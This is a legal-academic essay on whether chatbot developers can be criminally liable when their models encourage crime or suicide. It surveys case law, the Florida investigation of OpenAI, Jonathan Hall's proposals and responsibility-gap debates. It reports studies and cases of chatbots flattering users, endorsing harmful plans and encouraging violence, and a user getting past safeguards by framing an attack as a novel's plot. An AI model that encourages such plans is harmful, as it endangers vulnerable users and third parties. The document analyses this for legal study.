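If a court cannot find an intention in the chatbot that told Owen "yes, you can do it", it can still look for one among the people who built and run the chatbot. Those people can have intentions, but none of them had heard of Owen or chosen those words. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that a model can produce harmful text even when it never trained on anything like it.

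A prosecutor could try to treat the model's words as the company's in four ways: innocent agency, corporate attribution, vicarious liability, and direct liability as an accessory.

### Four routes to the company

A person who uses an innocent agent commits a crime through somebody who is not guilty of it. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

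A model fits the child's role well. Gabriel Hallevy, who argued that an AI system could be directly liable, also described this route, calling it perpetration via another. If a man instructs a chatbot to spend weeks urging his nephew to attack a neighbour, the man has encouraged the attack, even though software composed the sentences. A court that holds that only a person can be an innocent agent can treat the chatbot as a tool, like a recording.

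However, innocent agency transfers only the act, so the defendant must personally have the intention. The mother was guilty because she already wanted the baby dead when she handed over the bottle. A developer whose model unexpectedly encourages a burglar is more like the nurse, who had no such intention, although the developer had some reason to check for the risk.

Corporate attribution concerns whose mind counts as the company's. Under the traditional English rule, from *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), it is the mind of the directors and the few others who control the company. Parliament widened this in 2023 by making companies liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within his authority, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends that rule to offences generally. Both rules still require one guilty human being. One manager might know that the model flatters people,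 another might know that some users are planning crimes, and an engineer might have adjusted the training to raise approval ratings, without any of them intending to encourage a crime.

American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew to decide what their company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the appeal court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. Purpose is harder to combine than knowledge, because if each employee's aim is innocent, adding those aims together doesn't produce a guilty one.

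Under vicarious liability, an employer is criminally liable for an employee's crime. English criminal law allows this mainly for regulatory offences, while American federal law allows it more broadly. Just Security traces the federal rule to a 1909 case in which a railway's assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty if an employee breaks the law within the scope of his job, intending at least partly to benefit the company. Just Security suggests that courts may eventually ask whether an AI agent was acting within the scope of its "employment".

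A companion app that keeps a lonely user talking is arguably doing its job. But the railway was guilty because its manager was guilty, and he knew what he was paying. If the model has no guilty mind, there is no crime to attribute to the company. If functional intention counted, a court could attribute the model's intention to the company, but a model that aims only to please would still not meet the American purpose requirement.

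Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on this question. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require intent. A company can therefore be responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer, but it does not follow that the chatbot's words are grounds for attributing an intention to the company.

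The last route treats the developer as the accessory. Its act is training, releasing or running the model, and the court examines what its staff intended and knew at the time. This is the most straightforward of the four routes because it requires no fiction about the model. The difficulty is that the relevant decisions came months before the crime. The people who released Owen's chatbot knew only that some of its many users would be planning crimes, whereas the guide in *Maxwell* at least knew which men were going to attack which inn.

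### How courts infer a supplier's purpose

Companies rarely write down that they want their customers to commit crimes, so courts infer it from how they do business. In *People v. Lauria*, the case of the telephone answering service, the California court listed the signs that a supplier who knows about his customer's crimes also intends to further them:

- he has a stake in the crimes, for example because he charges criminals inflated prices;
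- his goods or services have no lawful use;
- he sells a customer far more than any lawful use could require, or criminals make up a large share of his trade.

None of these applied to Lauria, and his customers' offences were minor. But the court thought that a supplier who knew his service was being used for something as serious as collecting ransom money might be guilty on knowledge alone. Murder is obviously serious enough. However, the court had in mind positive knowledge of what a customer was doing, which a developer seldom has.

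Two federal prosecutions illustrate the difference between having criminals as customers and working for them. Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution. According to Just Security, prosecutors alleged that its staff removed explicit wording from the advertisements before publication, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and limited the number of reports sent to a child-protection centre. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others.

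Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 over shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. They alleged that the company kept shipping after repeated official warnings and the arrest of some pharmacy owners. The judge reportedly doubted that they could prove intention, and they dropped the case four days into the trial.

Just Security finds that Backpage differed from FedEx in three ways. Backpage gave detailed help with the illegal part of its customers' business, some of its help was useful only to people breaking the law, and it had designed its service around them. FedEx carried the pharmacies' parcels the same way it carried everyone else's. The comparison is useful but not a rule of law, because the Backpage defendants did not face accessory charges in the strict sense and the FedEx case ended without a ruling.

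A general-purpose chatbot resembles Backpage in giving detailed help, since it tailors its answer to each user's message. In other respects it is more like FedEx. It responds as warmly to a burglar as to a novelist or a woman opening a bakery, and its developer presumably makes no more money from the burglar. The detail is also weaker evidence of the developer's intent than it was of Backpage's, because Backpage's employees read the advertisements they were rewriting.

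The Supreme Court considered automated services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub, and Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The family argued that the companies knew Islamic State used their platforms, and that the companies' algorithms recommended its material to people likely to be interested. The court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that the algorithms matched any kind of content with any user likely to look at it, and that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

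*Taamneh* was a civil case, and a prosecutor would normally have to prove more than the family did. A developer could argue that training a model to be agreeable is similarly indifferent to content, since it favours approval whether the user is planning a bakery or a burglary. But Twitter was passing on what terrorists had written, whereas the developer's own system produces a chatbot's encouraging words. *Taamneh* therefore helps developers more on the mental element than on the conduct element.

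Federal prosecutors seem to share the court's caution. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", as Just Security reports. He was talking about digital assets but added that the law is neutral between technologies.

### Words sent to unknown readers

Publishers also supply text to people they will never meet. In *Attorney General v Able* (1984), the English government tried to stop a voluntary euthanasia society from supplying a guide to suicide by asking the High Court to declare that doing so was a crime under the *Suicide Act 1961*. The government had evidence linking the guide to fifteen suicides within eighteen months.

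Mr Justice Woolf refused to declare all sales of the guide criminal in advance, because some might meet the conditions for an offence and others would not. He accepted that supplying the guide could be an offence, but only if the supplier intended that somebody contemplating suicide would use it and be assisted or encouraged by it. The supplier also had to distribute the guide to such a person while still having that intention, and the reader had to be assisted or encouraged by it to attempt suicide.

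Parliament has since removed the third condition, but the first still matters for chatbots. Once the society learned of the fifteen deaths, it must have realised that more readers would probably use the guide, but Woolf did not treat that knowledge as settling what the society intended. The society was also more closely connected to its words than a developer is to a chatbot's, because somebody wrote and approved every sentence of the guide, and its whole subject was suicide.

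An American publisher came much nearer to liability in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin sold a manual for contract killers, and a man who had bought it murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. Relatives of the victims sued. To get a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever its motives, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it had intended the book to help murderers and knew they would use it. The appeal court held that freedom of speech did not protect a publisher with that intention, and sent the case back for trial. Paladin settled in 1999, before the trial took place.

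No developer is likely to make the same concession, but the court thought a jury could have inferred the intention without it, from the book's contents and Paladin's marketing. The manual was mostly instructions, which are assistance, but Judge Luttig noted that it also addressed the reader directly as a would-be killer and reassured him about going ahead. He distinguished ordinary publishers, who are not liable merely for foreseeing that a criminal will misuse something they print.

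A chatbot has no fixed text for a jury to read. The nearest equivalents are the system prompt, the persona description, the instructions given to raters and the advertising. A system prompt that tells a character to support whatever the user plans would be much better evidence of the developer's intention than a shocking reply, because a person wrote the prompt but may never have imagined the reply.

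### What a developer knows about its users as a group

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure.

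It did not estimate how many of these people received encouragement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 did. That would be 1,200 people a week. If *n* is the number of people at risk and *r* is the chance that any one of them receives an encouraging reply, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-r)^{n}$$

provided that the replies are independent of one another. The table sets *n* at 1.2 million and tries three assumed values of *r*.

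| Assumed rate | Expected number encouraged each week | Chance that at least one person is | Chance for any particular person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | Practically 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 | 70% | 0.0001% |

Even if the rate is a hundred times lower than first assumed, the developer can be practically certain that somebody will receive an encouraging reply this week, while also being practically certain that any particular user will not. Lawyers use the term "statistical knowledge" for the first kind of awareness, which is knowing that some people will be harmed at a given rate without knowing which ones.

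### How often models encourage harm

Researchers have measured something like *r* in several ways, with very different results.

Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, tested ten therapy and companion chatbots for *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He posed as troubled teenagers and put six harmful or unwise proposals to each. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32 percent, and none opposed all six. Clark counted endorsements of a plan, which is close to the legal idea of encouragement. But the sample was small, and some of the proposals were more foolish than dangerous.

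*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Au Yeung and colleagues, used scripted conversations in which a simulated user gradually became deluded. It tested eight models in sixteen conversations each, with twelve messages per conversation. In about 40 percent of the 128 conversations, the model never offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting that the user seek help. That is a serious failure, but failing to dissuade someone isn't the same as encouraging them.

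OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated version behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent does not measure how often the model encourages suicide or self-harm, because the company chose hard cases and counted every kind of unsatisfactory reply.

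In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, published *Killer Apps*, a study of ten chatbots in which testers posed as teenagers planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten usually gave some help, but the report singled out Character AI for actively encouraging violence as well. Assistance seems to have been much more common than encouragement, at least when testers asked for information.

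In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues examined more than 390,000 chat messages from nineteen people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. When these users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or helped them in about a third of cases. This rate will be far higher than the rate among users in general, because the participants were chosen for having been harmed.

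Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with its model Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed the user's belief that others were persecuting him. This figure doesn't measure encouragement of harm either, and a model classified the conversations.

None of these results gives *r*. Tests designed to provoke bad replies show that models will sometimes encourage harm when a conversation pushes them towards it, but not how often this happens in ordinary conversations. Only the provider has the records needed to find out, and Anthropic's analysis suggests that a provider can make a reasonable attempt. A developer that says it has no idea how often its model encourages violence may therefore have chosen not to look. American courts treat deliberate avoidance of the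 truth as knowledge, although they usually require the defendant to have been aware of a high probability that the fact was true.

### Whether statistical knowledge is enough

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons examined this problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A company planning a huge construction project may know from experience that some workers will die however careful it is. A driver who accelerates towards a pedestrian may be no more certain that somebody will die. Almost everyone judges the company and the driver differently, even though both act knowing that somebody will die as a result.

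One explanation is that the construction project is worth its risks and the driver's journey isn't. But Simons thinks the kind of knowledge matters too. The driver is willing to kill a particular person in front of him, whereas the company imposes a small risk on each of many workers. Enough of these small risks together make a death nearly certain, but that does not make a series of acceptable risks equivalent to a deliberate killing. In its restatement of tort law, the American Law Institute similarly suggests limiting liability based on substantial certainty of harm to cases where the defendant knows that a particular person, or someone in a small and localised group, will be hurt.

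If statistical knowledge were enough, a company with a safer chatbot could be guilty before one with a more dangerous chatbot. A start-up with 8,000 weekly users, 0.15 percent of them suicidal, would have twelve suicidal users a week. If its chatbot encouraged one in every 100 suicidal users, it would encourage someone about once every eight weeks. That chatbot would be ten times as dangerous to each suicidal user as that of the company with 800 million users, which has an assumed rate of one in 1,000. Yet the larger company can be certain that its chatbot will encourage someone this week, and the start-up can't. The start-up would also be nearly certain if the prosecutor chose to count a whole year, which is another reason to doubt that this kind of near-certainty measures anyone's guilt.

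The wording of the English statutes helps developers less than this argument does. Since the *Suicide Act 1961* does not require the defendant to have a particular person in mind, a jury could in theory find oblique intention in a defendant who is virtually certain that running a service will encourage somebody to attempt suicide. *Able* weighs against this reading, since Woolf had evidence of the rate of suicides linked to the guide and still asked what the supplier intended. But the society could not be sure that any future reader would act on its guide, and no court seems to have decided a case involving numbers as large as ChatGPT's.

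For crimes other than suicide, section 45 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* requires a belief that "the offence" will be committed, which suggests a more definite offence than whatever an unknown user might do. Section 46 better fits a provider that expects its chatbot's replies to lead to some violent crime but does not know which. Such a provider could then rely on the reasonableness defence in section 50. The trial would mainly examine the quality of its safeguards, which is much closer to a negligence inquiry than to an inquiry into intention.

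A provider that has statistical knowledge about its users can also learn about one person. Providers scan conversations for signs of danger, and employees sometimes read the results. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account before a February 2026 attack in British Columbia that killed eight people. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that staff considered telling the police and the company decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, but the user opened another.

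Once an employee has read a conversation, the company can no longer say that it knew only a rate. But knowing that a user is dangerous is different from knowing that the model is urging him on, and a company that bans the user has done the opposite of encouraging him. The case for knowledge would be strongest if staff read the encouraging replies, understood them and let the conversation continue. Awkwardly, this means that a provider that never reads flagged conversations is further from liability than one that does, unless a court finds that the provider was deliberately avoiding the truth.

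### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida prosecutors are now trying to connect a chatbot's replies with a company's state of mind. On 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. According to the Tallahassee Police Department's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), he killed two men and shot and wounded five other people, and another person was injured while running away. Phoenix Ikner, then a student at the university, is awaiting trial for murder and attempted murder.

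WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) reports that James Uthmeier, Florida's Attorney General, announced the investigation on 9 April 2026 and said it would also look at ChatGPT's "encouragement" of suicide. On 21 April, after prosecutors had reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, he announced that the investigation was criminal.

The theory appears in an announcement from the Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. In Florida, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" another person in a crime may be guilty as a principal if that person commits or attempts it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges, and that the investigation would determine whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility for ChatGPT's actions.

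Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the helper had a conscious intent that the crime be done. A person who answered Ikner's questions while understanding what he was planning might well have had that intent, or a jury might have inferred it. But OpenAI's employees didn't take part in the conversation, so comparing the model with a person doesn't establish what any of them intended.

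The subpoenas are better suited to that question. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on three subjects:

- users who threaten to harm others;
- users who threaten to harm themselves;
- cooperation with the police, including when to report possible crimes.

The subpoenas also requested a list of employees working on ChatGPT and a chart of the company's management on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes the subpoenas as covering how OpenAI trains its model to deal with threats, but the official list reads more naturally as a request for staff training materials. If so, these records would show what employees had to do when they found a dangerous user, but perhaps not why the model replied as it did.

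OpenAI denies responsibility. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told NPR that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, adds that the company says it volunteered information to the police. The denial of encouragement is plausible given the exchanges reported so far, since Ikner mostly asked for facts and received them. But the Florida statute also covers aiding, and information can aid a crime without encouraging it. Waters's point about public sources is relevant to intention, because giving everyone the same ordinary facts looks more like FedEx's conduct than Backpage's.

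Uthmeier acknowledged that he was in uncharted territory and did not know whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He said that his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". This combines several mental states. "Knew" concerns knowledge and "should have done" concerns negligence, and neither alone makes someone an accessory to murder. A&E Crime + Investigation's *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for Crimes Their Users Commit?* (2026) reports that even before the investigation began, the law professor Eugene Volokh thought criminal punishment of AI companies very unlikely.

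The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state brought a separate civil suit in June, while the criminal investigation was still going on. In September Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, although nobody had yet drafted the bill. He was still asking of company executives, "What intentionality was there?", as quoted in WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the proposal could reach any company with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. A prosecutor confident of proving intention under existing law would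 have less need for a new law based on control.

WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that Ikner's lawyers asked the state in October to disclose what the criminal investigation had found, and that his trial is set for June 2027. By the end of November 2026, no charges against OpenAI had been reported. The company was also defending civil suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

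### Three developers

A prosecutor's chances depend heavily on the kind of developer involved. Suppose three companies each run a companion app, and each app tells a user that his plan to attack a former colleague is brave.

The first company built the character to encourage attacks. Its founder hates a particular group of people, and he wrote a system prompt instructing the character to befriend angry young men and urge them to attack members of that group. The colleague is a member. The founder has never heard of this user, but he meant to embolden whoever talked to the character, and he wanted the attacks to happen. He is responsible for the encouragement through innocent agency or directly as an accessory, and his company is liable because he controls it. He would probably be guilty under *Jogee*, and he would also meet the *Peoni* test, since he sought to make the crime succeed. His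 prompt is comparable to Paladin's manual, but no concession is needed to establish his intention. Texas has banned developing or deploying systems with this sort of intention.

Such a developer may be rare. On a role-play service, another user may have written the prompt, as with the extremist characters that the terrorism reviewer Jonathan Hall tested. The intention then belongs to that user, and the company is at most a supplier that knew what was on its service. Its position is like Backpage's if its staff promoted such characters, and closer to Twitter's if they only failed to find them.

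The second company has no interest in violence. It trains its model to keep people talking, because longer conversations sell more subscriptions. Its researchers report that this has made the model approve of violent plans more often, and that a fix would slightly reduce the time people spend on the app. The managers read the report and release the model anyway.

These managers want engagement, and they would be just as pleased if no user ever felt braver about hurting anyone. Under Ward and colleagues' test, emboldening violent users is therefore a side effect of their plan. That would change if the report had found that violent users stayed on the app because the model emboldened them, and the managers had decided to keep those users. Emboldening them would then be the means to engagement, and an English court could treat it as intended. *Lauria* would also help the prosecutor, because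 the company would have a stake in the encouragement, though still not in the attacks.

Without that finding, the prosecutor has to rely on statistical knowledge. He could argue that the managers foresaw that some users were virtually certain to be encouraged. An English jury might accept this, though *Able* and Simons's argument both count against him. He would fail under the usual American rule, because it was not the managers' purpose to make any attack succeed. That result is uncomfortable, because the managers may have endangered more people than the founder did with his one hateful character. But they took a risk with other people's lives for money, and calling them accessories to murder would misdescribe that.

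The third company tested its model for encouragement of violence, trained it to discourage violent plans and monitored conversations. The reply got past these safeguards because the user had spent weeks describing his plan as the plot of a novel. The company knew that no safeguard works every time, so it too had statistical knowledge, but its conduct is evidence that it wanted the model to discourage violence. It would have a good defence under section 50, and none of the four routes shows that anyone in the company had the required intention.

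The difference between the second and third companies can shrink after release. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. But if a company with good safeguards learns from complaints that its model approves of attacks, and keeps it running through the quarter because subscriptions are strong, its earlier care no longer describes its state of mind. A court would have to ask what its managers knew during each week they kept the service open.

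## The view that responsibility lapses

A company's chatbot may call a user's planned attack brave even if the company has good safeguards. A court cannot try the chatbot, and nobody at the company wanted the user to feel braver. Some people would conclude that nobody encouraged him, though the words did harm, as a falling branch can. On their view, nobody is guilty of encouragement, and the law should accept this.

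### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Encouraging a crime or a suicide is wrongful only if someone intends to encourage it.
2. The model that produced the words intended nothing.
3. No human being intended those words.
4. So nobody wrongfully encouraged the user.

The premise about wrongfulness is only partly true of English law. It fits accessory liability and the *Suicide Act 1961*, but section 45 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* requires only belief, and the offence of encouraging terrorism requires only recklessness. The premise is also doubtful as a claim about blame. If a man's friend rings to say he is going to stab his brother, and the man answers "go on, then" because he wants to get back to his dinner, most people would think he had behaved very badly. He didn't intend to encourage a stabbing, but he should have taken more care.

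The premise about the model depends on how one defines intention, since a model that emboldens people as a means of pleasing them may have a functional intention to embolden them. If that counted as intention, the argument would fail. But the result in court would hardly change, because only the model would have the intention, and no court can try a model.

The remaining premise, that no human being intended those words, is nearly always true, but it is too weak to show that responsibility lapses. The founder who wanted his character to incite attacks chose none of its sentences, yet he intended the encouragement. The argument needs the stronger premise that no human being intended the user to be emboldened. The founder did intend this. The careful company did not, and neither, probably, did a company that releases a flattering model to sell subscriptions, unless it meant to keep users by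 emboldening them.

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that nobody wrongfully *encouraged* the user, not that nobody did anything wrong. A landlord who ignores a rotten staircase has not assaulted the tenant who falls through it, but he still bears considerable blame.

### Jonathan Hall and the closed loop

Jonathan Hall KC, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 to November 2026, came to the problem by trying some chatbots himself. When he used Character AI posing as an ordinary member of the public, a persona described as a senior leader of Islamic State tried to recruit him, according to LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024). He also made an "Osama bin Laden" persona, which did not stay up for long, but making it was not illegal, as Quinn notes in *GenAI Could Be Weaponised by Extremists, Warns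 UK Watchdog*.

Hall pointed out that the site's terms prohibited human users from submitting material that promoted terrorism but did not cover what the bots produced. The company replied that its terms forbade extremism and that its products should never encourage users to harm others. Hall concluded that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that "it is hard to identify a person who could in law be responsible" for a chatbot's encouragement of terrorism.

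In his annual report to Parliament, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) compares generative AI to a "wicked child", capable of harm but too young for criminal responsibility. Lawyers looking for a culpable adult must examine the child's upbringing, but many people took part in it and none of them could know what the child would say next.

He then considers which of those people might deserve prosecution. He thinks suppliers of computing power and of huge general datasets are too remote from any attack. He thinks the same of a company that releases a general-purpose model with too little attention to its safeguards, just as a knife manufacturer is too remote from a stabbing. He would consider prosecuting someone who trained a model specifically to produce terrorist material, or who removed a model's safeguards for that purpose.

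Hall's hardest case is a private conversation between one person and a chatbot, which he calls a closed loop. Britain's offences of encouraging terrorism mostly concern statements that one person publishes or passes on to others, and in a closed loop no person addresses another. A user who urges a chatbot to support terrorism commits none of these offences. The chatbot's builder doesn't know what it will produce, and Hall doubts that the builder could count as the publisher. He concludes that even someone who designed a chatbot to radicalise lonely people would escape these offences, and that the *Serious Crime Act 2007* would not help, because the conversation involves no terrorism offence that the designer could have encouraged.

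That conclusion seems too broad. A private conversation may involve no publishing offence, but a user who then kills somebody commits murder, and section 44 of the Act covers anyone who does an act capable of encouraging murder and intends to encourage it. A founder who built a character to urge attacks could be guilty under that section if a court accepted that releasing the character was his own act of encouragement. Hall's conclusion is more convincing for a chatbot that fills its users with hatred but never urges them to hurt anyone.

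Hall also asks whether a developer who learns that people are misusing a model has a duty to stop them. The best authority for such a duty is a 1983 case about a squatter who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he had created the danger and then done nothing about it. Hall knows of no case that extends this duty to someone whose product helps people to produce speech, such as the seller of a word processor, and he thinks it highly doubtful that a court would extend it to the creator of an AI model. But the developer's system composes the encouraging reply itself, which a word processor does not do, so the developer is rather closer to the squatter.

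### The offence Hall proposes

Under Hall's proposal, prosecutors would not have to connect a chatbot's maker with any particular user. He borrows the idea from the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under that Act, a person who makes or supplies a hacking tool, intending someone to use it for certain computer crimes, is guilty even if nobody does.

Hall first considers applying this to anyone who makes or supplies a model intending it to generate statements that encourage terrorism. He rejects that version partly because it would apply to satirists. It might also apply to every major developer, because Hall treats virtual certainty as intention, and the creator of a general model may be virtually certain that one of its millions of users will use it to produce terrorist material. He regards this as a defect in the draft, not a reason to prosecute developers. A narrower version, limited to programs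 specially designed to produce terrorist content, would be very hard to prove because so little extremist material meets the legal definitions. He therefore prefers an offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality.

Hall is tentative about whether the new offence is needed. When he wrote, Chail's was the only case he knew of in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. But he thought Parliament had been slow to react when the internet changed terrorism, and that a new offence would at least send technology companies a clear signal. As Home Secretary, Mahmood replied in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (2025) that her department would include his recommendation in its work on AI legislation. The government has also commissioned a review of the offence of encouraging terrorism, and the Independent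 Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Terms of Reference* (2026) cover how that offence should operate online.

Hall's offence would not have covered Sarai, which was a companion, not a recruiter. Allen thinks that in the near term an ordinary chatbot that confirms a disturbed user's grievances is probably more dangerous than one that extremists have built for the purpose. The offence would apply where a person had a malign aim from the start, and the lapse argument is already weak in those cases. It would not affect a company that merely trained its model to please users.

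### Whether there is a gap at all

We hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine because the manufacturer can know how it will behave and can change it if they dislike the result. In his 2004 paper on the responsibility gap, Andreas Matthias argued that this stops being true of machines that learn, because they keep changing their own behaviour after they leave the factory. He concluded that nobody then has enough control over what these machines do to be fairly held responsible for it.

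Language models only partly fit this description. A chatbot may remember a user's earlier messages, but the model underneath normally stays the same until the developer retrains it. The developer cannot predict a particular reply, but it can measure how often its model approves of violent plans, and retrain or withdraw the model if it does so too often. The manufacturer Matthias describes had much less control over a machine that kept learning in somebody else's house.

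Encouragement raises a problem of intention more than of control. If a developer could predict every reply its model would give, Matthias's worry would disappear. But the developer might still not care whether any user committed a crime, and in that case it would not be an accessory under the *Peoni* test.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that responsibility takes several forms and so is not simply present or absent. Philosophers distinguish whether an act reflects someone's character, whether they can be asked to give reasons for it, and whether others may blame or penalise them for it. Tigard thinks these ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology, and that people who see a gap have usually looked for only one of them.

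This is a good reply to anyone who claims that after a chatbot's encouragement there is nobody to hold responsible in any sense. Staff who never wanted to embolden a user can still be asked why they released a model they knew would flatter him. But a criminal court does not have Tigard's flexibility. A judge who finds that no defendant had the intention an offence requires cannot convict one merely because he owes the public an explanation. Even if Tigard is right about responsibility in general, the gap may still exist in the law of encouragement.

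### Krook's gap in accessory law

Krook argues that accessory law already contains such a gap, though he focuses mainly on AI agents that hire people through gig-work sites. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an agent to make him a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme staffed by people who may not know what they are working on. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent is not a legal person.

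Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable in each of five scenarios, which gives twenty answers. By his count, one is a clear yes, ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. The gap is narrower than these figures make it look, because five of the nine negative answers concern the agent itself, which no court could convict under present law, and in every scenario at least one human might be liable. His reasoning about users also relies partly on the *Chan Wing-Siu* rule on foresight, which *Jogee* abolished.

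Encouragement differs from Krook's scenarios because the person a chatbot encourages usually knows what he is doing, while the hired workers may not. If he commits a crime, he can normally be convicted of it, but there may be no accessory to convict.

Krook rules out punishing the AI but proposes several other reforms, and some suit encouragement better than others.

He suggests an offence of deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and admits that it might burden honest researchers. Applying it to encouragement raises a worse problem, because the person who bypasses a companion app's safeguards may be suicidal, and the offence would then criminalise someone the safeguards were meant to protect.

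Krook also suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was not at fault. He treats the user as the keeper, which makes sense for someone who releases an agent onto the internet. For a chatbot, the provider is more naturally the keeper, because the model runs on the provider's computers and only the provider can shut it down.

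For developers, Krook proposes strict liability for systemic risks and an Australian idea called systems intentionality, under which a court infers a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices and need not find one guilty employee. This is his most promising suggestion for encouragement, because the decisions that make a model flattering are usually spread across many people. But Krook would infer recklessness, rather than intention, from a poor safety culture. A company that trains for approval and ignores its own researchers' warnings does look reckless, but its systems are designed to win approval, not to bring about crime. The proposal would therefore fill the gap only for offences where recklessness is enough.

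### The case for accepting the lapse

A defender of this view can say that criminal blame should describe what somebody did. If prosecutors start with a terrible event and look for a company to convict of it, they will be tempted to stretch the meaning of intention until it fits. Hall makes a similar argument from fair labelling: the law should call people terrorists only when the word is apt, and it rarely is for someone who merely failed to prevent something. He also lists other ways of controlling developers, such as audits, licensing, civil claims and duties to report, none of which requires treating an engineer as if they had wanted an attack.

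Hall gives the example of Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near a mosque in Finsbury Park in 2017 and had been obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs. The BBC was not liable, and had no duty to consider that a viewer might react as he did. The example applies less well to chatbots, because a chatbot may be answering someone who has just told it his plans, and the BBC was not. But it shows that, under existing law, words can contribute to a murder without making anyone but the murderer guilty.

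The user also remains fully responsible for his own crime, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among everything that contributed to it. If Owen burgles the jeweller after a song on the radio gives him courage, the song can't bear any blame, but Owen is still guilty of the whole burglary. He would be just as guilty if a friend had egged him on.

Finally, some harms are misfortunes for which no one is to blame. A company may test its model carefully, respond promptly to complaints and still produce one disastrous reply to a user who has disguised his plan as a novel. People find this hard to accept, particularly when the company is rich. The philosopher John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a machine has done but there is no suitable person to punish. He sees a danger, among others, that they will find a scapegoat.

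### The case against

The argument that the user remains responsible fails for suicide. Someone who takes his own life commits no crime, and he is the person the words harmed. A human friend who urged him on would be the only offender, so if a chatbot did it instead, there may be no offender at all. Telling his family that he is responsible would be cruel. This doesn't prove that anyone at the company is guilty, since a death can be a misfortune without an offender, but nobody can accept the lapse of responsibility on the ground that the real wrongdoer will be punished anyway.

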